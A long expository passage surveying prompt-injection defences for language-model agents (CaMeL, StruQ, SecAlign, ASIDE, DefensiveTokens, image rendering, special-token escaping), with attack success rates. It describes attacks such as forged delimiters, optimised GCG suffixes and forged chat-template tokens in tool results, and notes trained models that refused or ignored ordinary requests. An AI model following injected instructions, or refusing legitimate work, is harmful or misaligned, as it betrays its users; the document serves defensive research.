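Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the extended version. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test can't show any benefit for that model. The researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

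On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. The extended version lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. One reason for the drop is that a planner has to write code to process a tool's output before the tool has returned any. The researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output to get reasonable results.

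### Tasks that leave the action to the text

Better models and descriptions won't help when a user asks an agent to follow steps written by someone else. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Fixed attacks on an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases involving such tasks, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for two groups of more precise requests.

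CaMeL's planner can't plan these tasks properly because it has to write the program before the list is read. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* describes the same failure when a user asks an agent to carry out the requests in emails from a certain address. The planner can have the reader fetch and summarise the emails, but the actions are described in text that the planner must not see.

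A developer could let the planner read the list and then write a new program. That would complete the task, but anyone who could edit the list could choose the agent's actions. Treating the list purely as data would keep the agent safe but leave the task undone, because the user wants the agent to follow the list's instructions.

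## Training models to keep data apart from instructions, 2024 to 2026

David C argues that a defence cannot enforce a boundary between instructions and data when the model has none. Some researchers have tried to create that boundary by training a model to obey only part of its input, or by changing how the untrusted part reaches it. Both methods require the surrounding software to identify the untrusted text. A mail program can label every email as data, but a chatbot can't easily separate a pasted letter from a user's question when both are in one message.

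### A prompt with two inputs

In 2022 Willison wanted a prompt with separate inputs for instructions and data. Chen, Piet and colleagues built a system with these inputs in *StruQ* (2024). Its front end, a conventional program, joins the two inputs with delimiters made of reserved tokens. It also deletes any copies of the delimiters from the data, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes. The repetition defeats the trick of nesting one delimiter inside another, which got past Kitty's first filter for pasted text.

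The researchers then trained two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on examples that each contained an instruction, a good answer and usually some data. They left half of the examples unchanged. In most of the rest, they added an instruction from another example to the data, sometimes after a fake answer and made-up delimiters, and kept the original answer as the target. The added instructions came from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the models couldn't recognise them by topic or wording and had to learn to use their position.

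The choice of training injections seems to matter. A rival method called BIPIA trained on injections that differed in kind from the genuine instructions. A simple attack succeeded against it 5 per cent of the time on BIPIA's own test data, but 54 per cent on StruQ's.

StruQ needs both the filter and the training. Training teaches the model to obey whatever follows the real instruction delimiter, so a forged copy would work if the filter missed it. The filter can remove only the delimiters on its list. Chen and colleagues tried nine imitations of the delimiters, with changes such as a typo, a missing colon or a similar word. These succeeded 61 to 93 per cent of the time against undefended models, but at most 1 per cent against StruQ.

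The filter meets the first condition for escaping, because the real delimiters form a short, complete list. The training has to meet the second, that the receiver apply its rules every time. The researchers tested this on 208 tasks, using injections that asked the model to print a particular word:

| Attack | Llama | Llama with StruQ | Mistral | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction in the data | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
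| Fake answer, real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Text refined by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised with the model's internal calculations | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The last attack, GCG, needs a copy of the model and about 256,000 queries for each task, so most attackers could not run it against a commercial service. But it shows that StruQ's model has only a strong tendency to ignore instructions in the data, and can still be made to follow them.

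Training still worked much better than changing the prompt's wording. The attack with real delimiters succeeded against Llama 85 per cent of the time when the data was in quotation marks, and 39 per cent of the time when the task was repeated after the data. StruQ had little effect on ordinary performance. GPT-4 rated Llama's answers above an older model's 67.6 per cent of the time with StruQ and 67.2 per cent without it. For Mistral, StruQ lowered the figure from 80.0 to 78.7 per cent.

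### Ranking the sources

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI extended the idea from two parts to several in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every instruction with full privileges, and proposed the kind of ranking that OpenAI later used in the gpt-oss models.

A ranking is harder to teach than StruQ's rule, because a model should follow many of the lower-ranked instructions. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, the bot should agree when a customer asks it to speak Spanish but not when the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues therefore made two kinds of training example:

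- For compatible instructions, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. The model learned to answer the whole request.
- For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, so a model that strictly followed this policy would have the same trouble with an online to-do list as CaMeL does.

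After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63 per cent. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30 per cent, although the training included no jailbreaks. The model also began to ignore or refuse some harmless requests. OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini.

Later work has added more levels to the hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level version that accounts for the severity of each violation. For example, a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules counts as worse than a conflict between neighbouring levels.

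Training a model to trust roles also makes mistakes in the surrounding software more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that if the software puts untrusted text under a privileged role, the model's training gives that text more influence. Even training data collected for other purposes has this effect, because the assistant follows the system message in most recorded conversations.

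### Penalising the wrong answer

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), a paper by some of the same researchers as StruQ, argues that StruQ's training objective is incomplete because it raises the probability of the right answer but never shows the model the answer an attacker wants. A model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens can produce *V*ᴸ different outputs of length *L*, so making one of them more likely does little to suppress any other.

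SecAlign trains the model on a preferred answer and a rejected answer to each prompt. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data describes what the function should do, which is determine whether a number is prime. The researchers add the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" to the data. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. A program can produce such examples by joining pieces of existing ones, so nobody has to label them by hand.

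The training then minimises this quantity, called the loss:

```
G    = log p(preferred) − log p₀(preferred)
B    = log p(rejected)  − log p₀(rejected)
loss = −log σ(0.1 × (G − B))
```

*p* is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and *p*₀ is that probability before training. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, *G* and *B* are both 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training leaves the preferred answer as likely as before but lowers log *p* for the rejected answer by 20, making that answer about 485 million times less likely. The loss falls to −log σ(2), or 0.13. StruQ's loss would not change, because it depends only on the preferred answer.

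The strongest automated attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time against a Mistral model trained with SecAlign and 8 per cent against a Llama 3 model trained the same way, compared with 27 and 45 per cent when the models were trained with StruQ. None of the hand-written attacks worked on the SecAlign models, and Chen and colleagues found no loss in the quality of ordinary answers.

### A model that ignored its user

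That last finding did not hold for a larger model working as an agent. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 59.8 to 6.2 per cent.

SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the user's request often comes last, after the developer's instructions. When a user asked a model with this flaw to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty reply. Wang, Jiang and colleagues had seen the opposite shortcut in their experiments on roles, where a model followed whatever came first.

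Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. It also uses the model's own earlier answers as training targets, because training on an outdated model's answers had pulled it towards that model's style. With both changes, Llama completed 84.5 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks, more than the original model did. The researchers could not fully explain the gain, and other models they trained this way performed slightly worse than before.

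The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7 to 1.9 per cent. On InjecAgent, which tests whether injected text can make an agent misuse its tools, it fell from 53.8 to 0.5 per cent.

A defence of this kind should also leave legitimate text usable, as doubling the apostrophe in SQL does for the name O'Reilly. The researchers asked the models to rewrite sentences that were themselves commands, without carrying them out. The original Llama did this correctly 19.8 per cent of the time and the trained one 78.9 per cent. The training had apparently taught the model to handle commands as text, which is more useful than teaching it to ignore them.

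Optimised attacks remained a problem, and Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection "is not solved". GCG succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time against the trained 70-billion-parameter model, 53.8 per cent against SecAlign and 98.1 per cent without a defence. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded even more often.

### Rotating the data

All these methods use the same embeddings for instructions and data, which is what Pant and colleagues based their argument on. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives data separate embeddings.

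One way to keep data apart from instructions would be to learn a second embedding for every token. That would double the size of the embedding table, and most training text has no labels to show which words are instructions. The security company Preamble holds a patent on the related idea of using separate token sets for trusted and untrusted text.

ASIDE adds nothing to learn. It looks up the usual embedding for each token and, if the software has labelled the token as data, rotates the embedding by 90 degrees. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs, swaps each pair and reverses the sign of the number that is now first:

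```
(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄)  →  (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃)
```

Suppose the embedding of "approve" had only four numbers instead of thousands:

```
In the recruiter's instructions:  ( 3, 1, −2,  4)
In the candidate's CV:            (−1, 3, −4, −2)
```

The two versions have the same length, since the squares of each version's numbers add up to 30. They are at right angles, since multiplying their numbers position by position and adding the results gives −3 + 3 + 8 − 8 = 0. The rotation also preserves the angles between data words, so "approve" and "accept" remain as similar within the CV as before.

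The rotation happens after the text has become tokens and depends only on the software's label, so an attacker who can type an imitation of a delimiter still has no way to type an unrotated word.

The model still has to learn what the rotation means, so Zverev and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary examples of instructions and data that contained no attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with delimiters and a prompt that explained which part was instructions and which was data.

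The separation test placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case but not in the second. ASIDE raised the score for every model, by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Qwen3 8B, for example, went from 45.3 to 71.4 per cent. A separate test on that model compared rotation angles, and 90 degrees worked best.

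The effect on attacks was smaller and less even. Across the six models, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent for instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages, and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent for attacks taken from the StruQ paper. On the StruQ attacks, the rate fell from 33.4 to 9.6 per cent for Mistral 7B, but only from 44.3 to 43.7 per cent for Llama 2 7B. Ordinary performance mostly stayed close to that of the comparison models. Mistral's score on one measure fell from 45.0 to 25.3 per cent, but the researchers thought the measure was unreliable because Mistral did slightly better on another.

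Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B help explain these results. A simple classifier could perfectly tell instruction tokens from data tokens as soon as they entered the ASIDE model, but in the comparison model it could do so reliably only after several layers. When the researchers gave injected text the unrotated embeddings, attacks succeeded almost twice as often, so the rotation causes some of the protection.

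ASIDE therefore answers Pant and colleagues' point about embeddings, but a model with perfect information about where text came from can still follow instructions in it. The researchers did not test attacks optimised against ASIDE. An attacker who knew about the rotation could not undo it, but could still look for wording that works after rotation.

### Markers that nobody can type

StruQ, SecAlign and ASIDE all change the model, so every developer who uses the changed model gets both the defence and its drawbacks. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the model unchanged and trained five extra embeddings to place before the prompt. Developers who don't need the protection can omit the embeddings and use the original model.

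Training directly adjusts the roughly 20,000 numbers that make up the five embeddings, using examples like StruQ's, and the resulting embeddings do not correspond to any word. In one Llama model, the absolute values of the numbers in a learned embedding add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for an ordinary token. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that no warning written in words could have the same effect.

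The tests covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On TaskTracker, a benchmark with about 31,000 examples, average attack success fell from 27 to 0.24 per cent, about as low as with StruQ or SecAlign. Against GCG, with an attacker who knew the five embeddings, attack success fell only from 95.2 to 48.8 per cent. On the main measure, the quality of ordinary answers rose or fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The position of the embeddings in the prompt made a large difference. On the Llama model, five embeddings learned for the end of the prompt stopped the hand-written attacks but cut the model's score for ordinary answers from 29.1 to 5.1 per cent.

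In *LTBD* (October 2026), Zhao, Xu and colleagues used four learned embeddings as delimiters to mark the beginning and end of the instruction and of the data. On the same four models, hand-written attacks never succeeded on one benchmark and succeeded 0.11 to 0.19 per cent of the time on TaskTracker.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the defence's success to where the embeddings are placed. When they put all four at the front of a Llama 3.1 prompt, attacks succeeded 23.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when the embeddings marked the boundaries. But the five DefensiveTokens also held attacks on that model to 0.5 per cent, and they sit at the front of the prompt, so the details of the training must matter too.

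LTBD's claim to preserve performance better than StruQ and SecAlign is also hard to judge, because its own scores are not comparable with those it lists for the other two methods. The listed scores match the ones in the DefensiveTokens paper, which reports 26.5 per cent for the undefended Llama 3, while LTBD's own test gave that model 33.8 per cent.

The paper's adaptive attacker knows the four delimiters and forges them in five different patterns. These attacks succeeded at most 0.48 per cent of the time, but the researchers had used the same five patterns in training. They did not run GCG or any other attack that searches for new wording, and GCG is where DefensiveTokens did worst. (Forged delimiters raise a separate question about the software that turns text into tokens, which the next section takes up.)

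### Showing the text as a picture

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) are sceptical about applying database-style delimiters and escaping to language models, because "a language model is neither a SQL parser nor a human reader". Their method, Pictionary, gives the model untrusted text as an image of black letters on a white background, while the user's request stays as text.

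The method exploits the fact that models learn to follow instructions mostly from text, while pictures usually appear in training as something to describe. The researchers gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one in a picture. Claude Haiku 4.5 was twice as likely to follow the text as the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 was 300 times as likely. When the picture contained the only instruction, all six models nearly always followed it, so they had no trouble reading it.

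In one of the new tests, pictures cut attack success on GPT-5.4 mini from 75 per cent to zero, and the model still answered every question about the documents correctly. So pictures, unlike the Base64 encoding in Microsoft's spotlighting tests, don't seem to protect by being hard to read.

The researchers first used seven fixed attack templates on ten models. They then pooled the attacks found by two automated methods and by seven human experts, who worked for a total of 144 hours, and tried the whole pool on six models. In the pooled test, a case counted as a success for the attacker if any attack in the pool worked. All the figures below come from AgentDojo, but the pooled test used only its banking tasks:

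| Model | Fixed attacks, text | Fixed attacks, picture | Pooled attacks, text | Pooled attacks, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

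Pictures helped Claude Haiku 4.5 a great deal but barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They made little difference for the two models that were already the most resistant.

The effect on performance depends on the task. On customer-service tasks, three models' scores fell by between 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points. On a test of fixing real software, Kimi-K2.6 did as well as before, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66 to 56 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66 to 57. A code edit has to match the existing code exactly, so misreading one character can ruin it. Sending pictures also costs more, but at most doubled the price in the researchers' measurements.

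Pictionary gives no protection when the untrusted material is already a picture, such as a screenshot or a scanned letter. Training could also remove the habit it depends on. After Zhang and colleagues trained three models on harmless instructions in pictures, attacks delivered as pictures succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. A company that trains a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen might weaken the defence without meaning to.

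### A low rate and a guarantee

The leading laboratories also train their models against prompt injection, and fixed attacks now rarely succeed against the most resistant models. In the table above, Claude Opus 4.7 resisted all the fixed attacks on AgentDojo. Claude Haiku 4.5 looked about equally safe on this measure, letting through only 1.5 per cent of them, but the pooled attacks compromised it in almost every case.

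The kind of injection matters as much as the attacker's effort. In the Meta-SecAlign tests, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time on AgentDojo and 52.6 per cent on SEP, a benchmark that adds an unrelated request to the data. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2.3 and 74.6 per cent. Many of the SEP requests are harmless questions, such as what a bed is for, and a model may answer one because it seems helpful. But the model is still following an instruction in the data, so a general rule against doing that can't explain the low attack success rate on AgentDojo.

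Even a measured success rate of zero doesn't rule out successful attacks. If none of 208 attacks succeeds, the true rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 1.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker also doesn't pick attacks at random from the tester's collection, and can keep trying, as the attacker could in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5.

A parameterised query guarantees protection because of how the database works, so it covers every possible input, including those attackers have not thought of. The conventional software in StruQ and ASIDE offers a similar guarantee. StruQ's front end always removes its delimiters from the data, and ASIDE always rotates the embeddings of words it has labelled as data, but how the model then responds can only be measured by testing.

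## Escaping the chat-template markers, the experiments of 2026

The part of a prompt that marks turns, roles and tool results does have a fixed form. It consists of reserved tokens from a short list, which conventional software inserts. If that software never turns untrusted text into a reserved token, it has escaped this part of the prompt completely. Three studies from 2026 examined how often existing software fails to do this and how much successful escaping hinders an attacker.

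### From marker text to reserved token

A reserved token has a number and usually a name, a string of characters that anyone can type. In Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini, for example, the token that opens the assistant's turn has the number 32001, and its name is a word enclosed in punctuation marks.

Chat software often fills in the whole chat template, including the names of the markers between messages, before it passes the string to the tokenizer. The tokenizer first replaces each reserved token's name with its number from a table. Nothing in the string shows whether a name came from the template or from a message. If a web page contains the name of the marker that opens a system message, the model therefore receives the same token that opens a genuine one.

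Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, called this equivalent to SQL injection, as Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, reports. The remedy is to give the model the reserved token only when the template wrote the name. When the same characters come from a document, the tokenizer should cut them up like any other text. For the Phi-3-mini marker, the two results are:

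```
From the template:  32001
From a document:    529  29989  465  22137  29989  29958
```

Both lines decode to exactly the same characters. Escaping a marker in this way changes only the numbers that the model receives and leaves the text intact, whereas escaping an apostrophe for a database adds a character, and caret notation changes what the reader of a terminal sees.

*Little Bobby endoftext* (Carlini, 2023) described an early case and called these tokens control characters. While helping with tokenizer code, GPT-4 produced the token that marks the end of a document, then changed the subject to obesity, as if it had started another document. The marker did not have this effect in Carlini's own messages. Carlini compared the flaw to null byte injection, in which a NUL ends a string early. OpenAI was not worried that anyone would exploit it.

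A more serious case affected vLLM, a program that many organisations use to run language models on their own servers. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), vLLM treated the names of image and video markers in a text prompt as real markers. A remote user could exploit this to make the server unavailable. The flaw had been present since version 0.6.1 and was fixed in version 0.20.0.

### A setting that misses the tool markers

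Hugging Face's widely used tokenizer software has a setting called `split_special_tokens`, described on its *Tokenizer* reference page. The setting is off by default. When a developer turns it on, the tokenizer splits the names of special tokens into ordinary tokens.

The setting applies only to tokens that the model's developer has declared "special". A developer can also add tokens to the vocabulary without declaring them special, and the tokenizer still never splits them. Many of the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's private reasoning are tokens of this kind. This is probably because software can leave out special tokens when it turns a model's output back into text, and an agent needs the tool markers in that output to identify which tool to run.

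In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested whether tokenizers turn marker names in a user's message into reserved tokens. They started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public website, then excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running the publisher's code. They tested each of the remaining 256.

It did so for all 256. With the setting on, 56.6 per cent were still vulnerable, though the figure varied widely between developers:

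| Developer or family | Tokenizers tested | Vulnerable with the setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google, OpenAI | 16 | 0.0% |
| All 256, including others | 256 | 56.6% |

Willison had suggested using Hugging Face's function for filling in chat templates, which should handle the problem, but he wanted confirmation. Yang and colleagues found that marker names in a message still became reserved tokens in 99.6 per cent of cases when passed through that function.

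A second audit, *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), gave a similar result. It examined 400 popular chat models, which shared 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the setting left at least one tool or reasoning marker that an outsider could forge.

This gap matters because an agent reads most of its untrusted text as tool results. A developer who tests the setting on the user-turn marker will see it work and may reasonably assume that it covers the other markers. The tokenizer gives no error or warning about the markers it skips. Terminal filters that removed ESC but not character 155 had the same weakness.

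### Tokens without names

*Control Tokens*, a page in Mistral AI's documentation, describes a way to avoid the problem. In Mistral's first tokenizer, the markers around an instruction were ordinary text, so users could type them and break up the conversation. In later versions, the markers exist only as token numbers. The documentation still prints names for them, but only so that people can discuss them, and the tokenizer is never supposed to receive those names.

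The protection also depends on the software that runs the model. Yang and colleagues tested Mistral's Ministral-3-8B with the standard tokenizer software and could forge its markers, as they could with other developers' models.

Their own scheme, nameless tokenization, separates the two jobs that a tokenizer does for a prompt:

1. The software copies the tokenizer and empties the copy's table of names, so that the copy can't turn any name into a reserved token.
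2. It fills in the chat template, with a placeholder where each message belongs.
3. It finds the markers that the template wrote and replaces them with their numbers.
4. It puts the messages back and cuts all the remaining text into tokens with the copied tokenizer.

This defence is close to a parameterised query. The software sets the markers before it processes any message, and nothing in a message can add one. The defence also needs no list of attacks. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 variations on marker names, changing capitals, spacing and Unicode form. The standard tokenizer produced a reserved token from 27.3 per cent of them, and from 5.1 per cent with the setting on. The nameless tokenizer necessarily produced none.

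On harmless prompts, the scheme produced the same tokens as the standard tokenizer. The guarantee covers only text, so it does not help if a service lets callers supply token numbers directly.

Zhan and colleagues independently built a similar encoder and found that emptying the table is enough only if no other part of the tokenizer can produce a reserved token. In Kimi-K2, five tool markers are part of the ordinary vocabulary, so the encoder has to exclude their token numbers separately. An encoder can also skip the table by calling the part of the tokenizer that splits ordinary words. This works on a marker name, but it loses spaces at the start of a text, drops some accents and returns nothing for an emoji.

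Neither scheme requires changing the model, so a developer can guarantee that untrusted text contains no reserved tokens. How much protection this gives depends on whether a model responds to a forged marker's token or to its text.

### Escaping meant for a web page

In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested role injection in prompts built with Handlebars. This program fills in templates, originally for web pages, and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel uses it for prompts. When a developer puts a variable's name in double braces, Handlebars escapes the value for HTML. In triple braces, it inserts the value unchanged. The documentation presents double braces as the safe choice, which they are for a web page.

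HTML escaping replaces angle brackets, quotation marks and a few other characters with codes. It leaves square brackets, colons and the hash signs that mark headings alone. The following invented markers have the same shapes as those in real chat formats:

| Kind of marker | Before escaping | After escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Angle brackets | `<speaker>` | `&lt;speaker&gt;` |
| Square brackets | `[speaker]` | `[speaker]` |
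| Name and colon | `Speaker:` | `Speaker:` |
| Heading | `### Speaker` | `### Speaker` |

The safe option changes only the marker in angle brackets, so it gives no protection to a developer whose prompts use headings, and the documentation doesn't warn of this. As in MITRE's example of the user name that ended up in a shell, the program escapes the text correctly but for a different receiver.

Rashidi then measured the effect on four models. The test used 16 situations, such as answering a support ticket or translating a document. In each one, the developer's instructions contained a secret, and an attacker controlled one field. The attacker told the model either to abandon its task and print a code or to reveal the secret. The injected text used one of six families of markers, or none. Combining the 16 situations, seven marker options, two goals and two kinds of braces gives 16 × 7 × 2 ×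 2 = 448 prompts. Rashidi added 32 harmless prompts and ran all 480 three times on each model, for a total of 5,760 trials costing $1.63.

Escaping reduced attacks on the task by different amounts:

| Model | Unescaped | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The averages hide large differences between markers. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

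| Markers in the injected text | Unescaped | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 90% |
| Headings | 88% | 88% |
| Name and colon | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 format, square and angle brackets | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML format, angle brackets | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 format, angle brackets | 56% | 12% |
| Tags like those in web pages | 94% | 75% |

Escaping helped only where it changed the markers. It could do little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which nearly always followed the injected instruction even without markers. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack with or without escaping, so escaping could not improve its results. Secrets were harder to extract: GPT-4o mini revealed them in 13 per cent of trials with or without escaping, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

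Each figure for a single marker family comes from only 16 situations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The table also can't show whether markers make an attack stronger than a plain instruction, because Rashidi changed the format of the developer's whole prompt along with the attacker's markers.

The larger limitation is that Rashidi sent every prompt to a commercial service as a single user message. The markers reached the models as ordinary text, never as reserved tokens, so the results describe how models react to text that looks like a marker. Rashidi expects escaping to make more difference on systems where untrusted text can become a real marker.

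Rashidi calls the escaping "free and harmless" and recommends leaving it on while adding a proper defence. But the experiment used harmless prompts only to check for false alarms, not to measure the quality of the answers. HTML escaping turns `a < b` into `a &lt; b`. A model can usually read the escaped text, but the change may matter if the user wants an exact copy of some code.

### The same text with different tokens

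Zhan and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the text the same and changing the tokens. They built on *ChatInject* (2025), which had shown that agents follow an injected instruction more often when it is wrapped in the model's own chat template. On AgentDojo, the wrapping raised the average attack success rate from 5.18 to 32.05 per cent. Grok-2, whose template has only a light separator between roles, was affected much less.

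A real template marker has both a distinctive text and a reserved token, so the *ChatInject* result could come from either. To separate them, Zhan and colleagues hid forged markers in a tool result and gave each model the same characters in two forms:

- In the reserved form, each forged marker became a reserved token.
- In the ordinary form, the tokenizer cut each forged marker into ordinary pieces.

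The ordinary form is 7 to 33 tokens longer than the reserved form, and the extra tokens might disturb the model. The researchers therefore made a second version of the reserved form, splitting some nearby words into unusually small pieces until it had as many tokens as the ordinary form. The difference between the attack success rates of this version and the ordinary form shows how much the reserved tokens help the attacker.

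They used 400 InjecAgent cases for each of two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker wants the agent to do something harmful with a tool, and in the other, the attacker wants it to steal the user's data. They ran everything at least three times. For comparison, a further version replaced the markers with plain labels such as "System:".

| Model | Attack | Plain labels | Ordinary form | Reserved form, same length | Gap in points |
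|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 58.2 |
| | Data theft | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 60.0 |
| | Data theft | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 58.6 |
| | Data theft | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 8.1 |
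| | Data theft | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 0.5 |

(The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding.) The extra tokens made almost no difference, since the longer reserved version stayed within 1.7 points of the original.

For three of the four model families, the reserved tokens accounted for 39 to 66 points of the attack's success. On Llama, forged markers in the ordinary form worked less well than plain labels. For these models, changing the tokens removed most of the benefit of forging a marker, even though the attack's text was unchanged.

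Qwen3-8B behaved differently because it responded strongly to the markers' text. Capitalising the first letter of each marker, with the markers in ordinary form, cut the attack success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but by less than 10 on the other models. Qwen3-8B also writes out its reasoning before it acts. With this turned off, the reserved form worked about as well as before, but the ordinary form's success rate fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent, widening the gap between the two forms from 8 to 50 points. Apparently the model needed its reasoning to recognise the start of a new message from the text, but not from the reserved token.

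An earlier study by Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B and found no effect. Splitting the markers lowered the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool only from 100.00 to 99.99 per cent. Zhan and colleagues got nearly the same result when they repeated that measurement on their own data, although the same split reduced actual attacks by 54 points. The researchers measured the probability of the tool's name after making the model begin a tool call, when it was already too high to show a difference.

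### Where a reserved token gets its effect

Zhan and colleagues also tried replacing only the embeddings at the positions of the forged markers. The attack on Llama succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time with the right marker's embedding, 96.1 per cent with that of a different reserved token, and 58.4 per cent with the average of the embeddings for the marker's ordinary pieces. The effect therefore doesn't depend on having exactly the right marker.

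Training a model to follow instructions appears to produce this effect. The researchers compared three trained models with their base versions, which had not had this training. All three trained models favoured the attacker's tool more when the markers were reserved tokens, while none of the base versions did and two favoured it less. During this training, a model sees reserved tokens only at the real boundaries between messages, so it probably learns that an instruction may follow one.

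An outsider who can forge the token benefits from that lesson, which is a good reason to escape the token. On AgentDojo, where an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's whole task, the ordinary form of escaping reduced the attack success rate by 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. With Llama on the banking tasks, the rate fell from 22.5 to 6.7 per cent, and the agent completed about the same share of the user's own tasks.

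The defence also had no measurable effect on normal use. Zhan and colleagues ran 562 harmless tool results from the two benchmarks through their encoder for three of the models, and no tokens changed. However, an adaptive attacker who knew about the defence regained most of the lost success, coming within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended rate for harmful actions.

### When the token adds only seven points

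Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect at first. They gave five models three simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive, with 296 texts in all. They added the same instruction to every text and changed only what came before it:

| What came before the instruction | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelt markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
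| Markers for a new user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Markers for a tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |
| Markers for a system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |

The forged user message succeeded 62.4 per cent of the time without markers. Adding markers, which the nameless tokenizer treats as ordinary text, raised the rate to 92.8 per cent, so the look of the markers added 30.4 points. Turning them into reserved tokens raised it to 99.9 per cent, only 7.1 points more. Misspelt markers, which never become reserved tokens, worked as well as correctly spelt ones treated as ordinary text.

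This seems to contradict the gaps of 39 to 66 points that Zhan and colleagues reported, but both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so their results can be compared on the same model. In this test, the reserved tokens added only 0.3 points on Llama because the ordinary form already succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. Deng and colleagues found no effect for the same reason.

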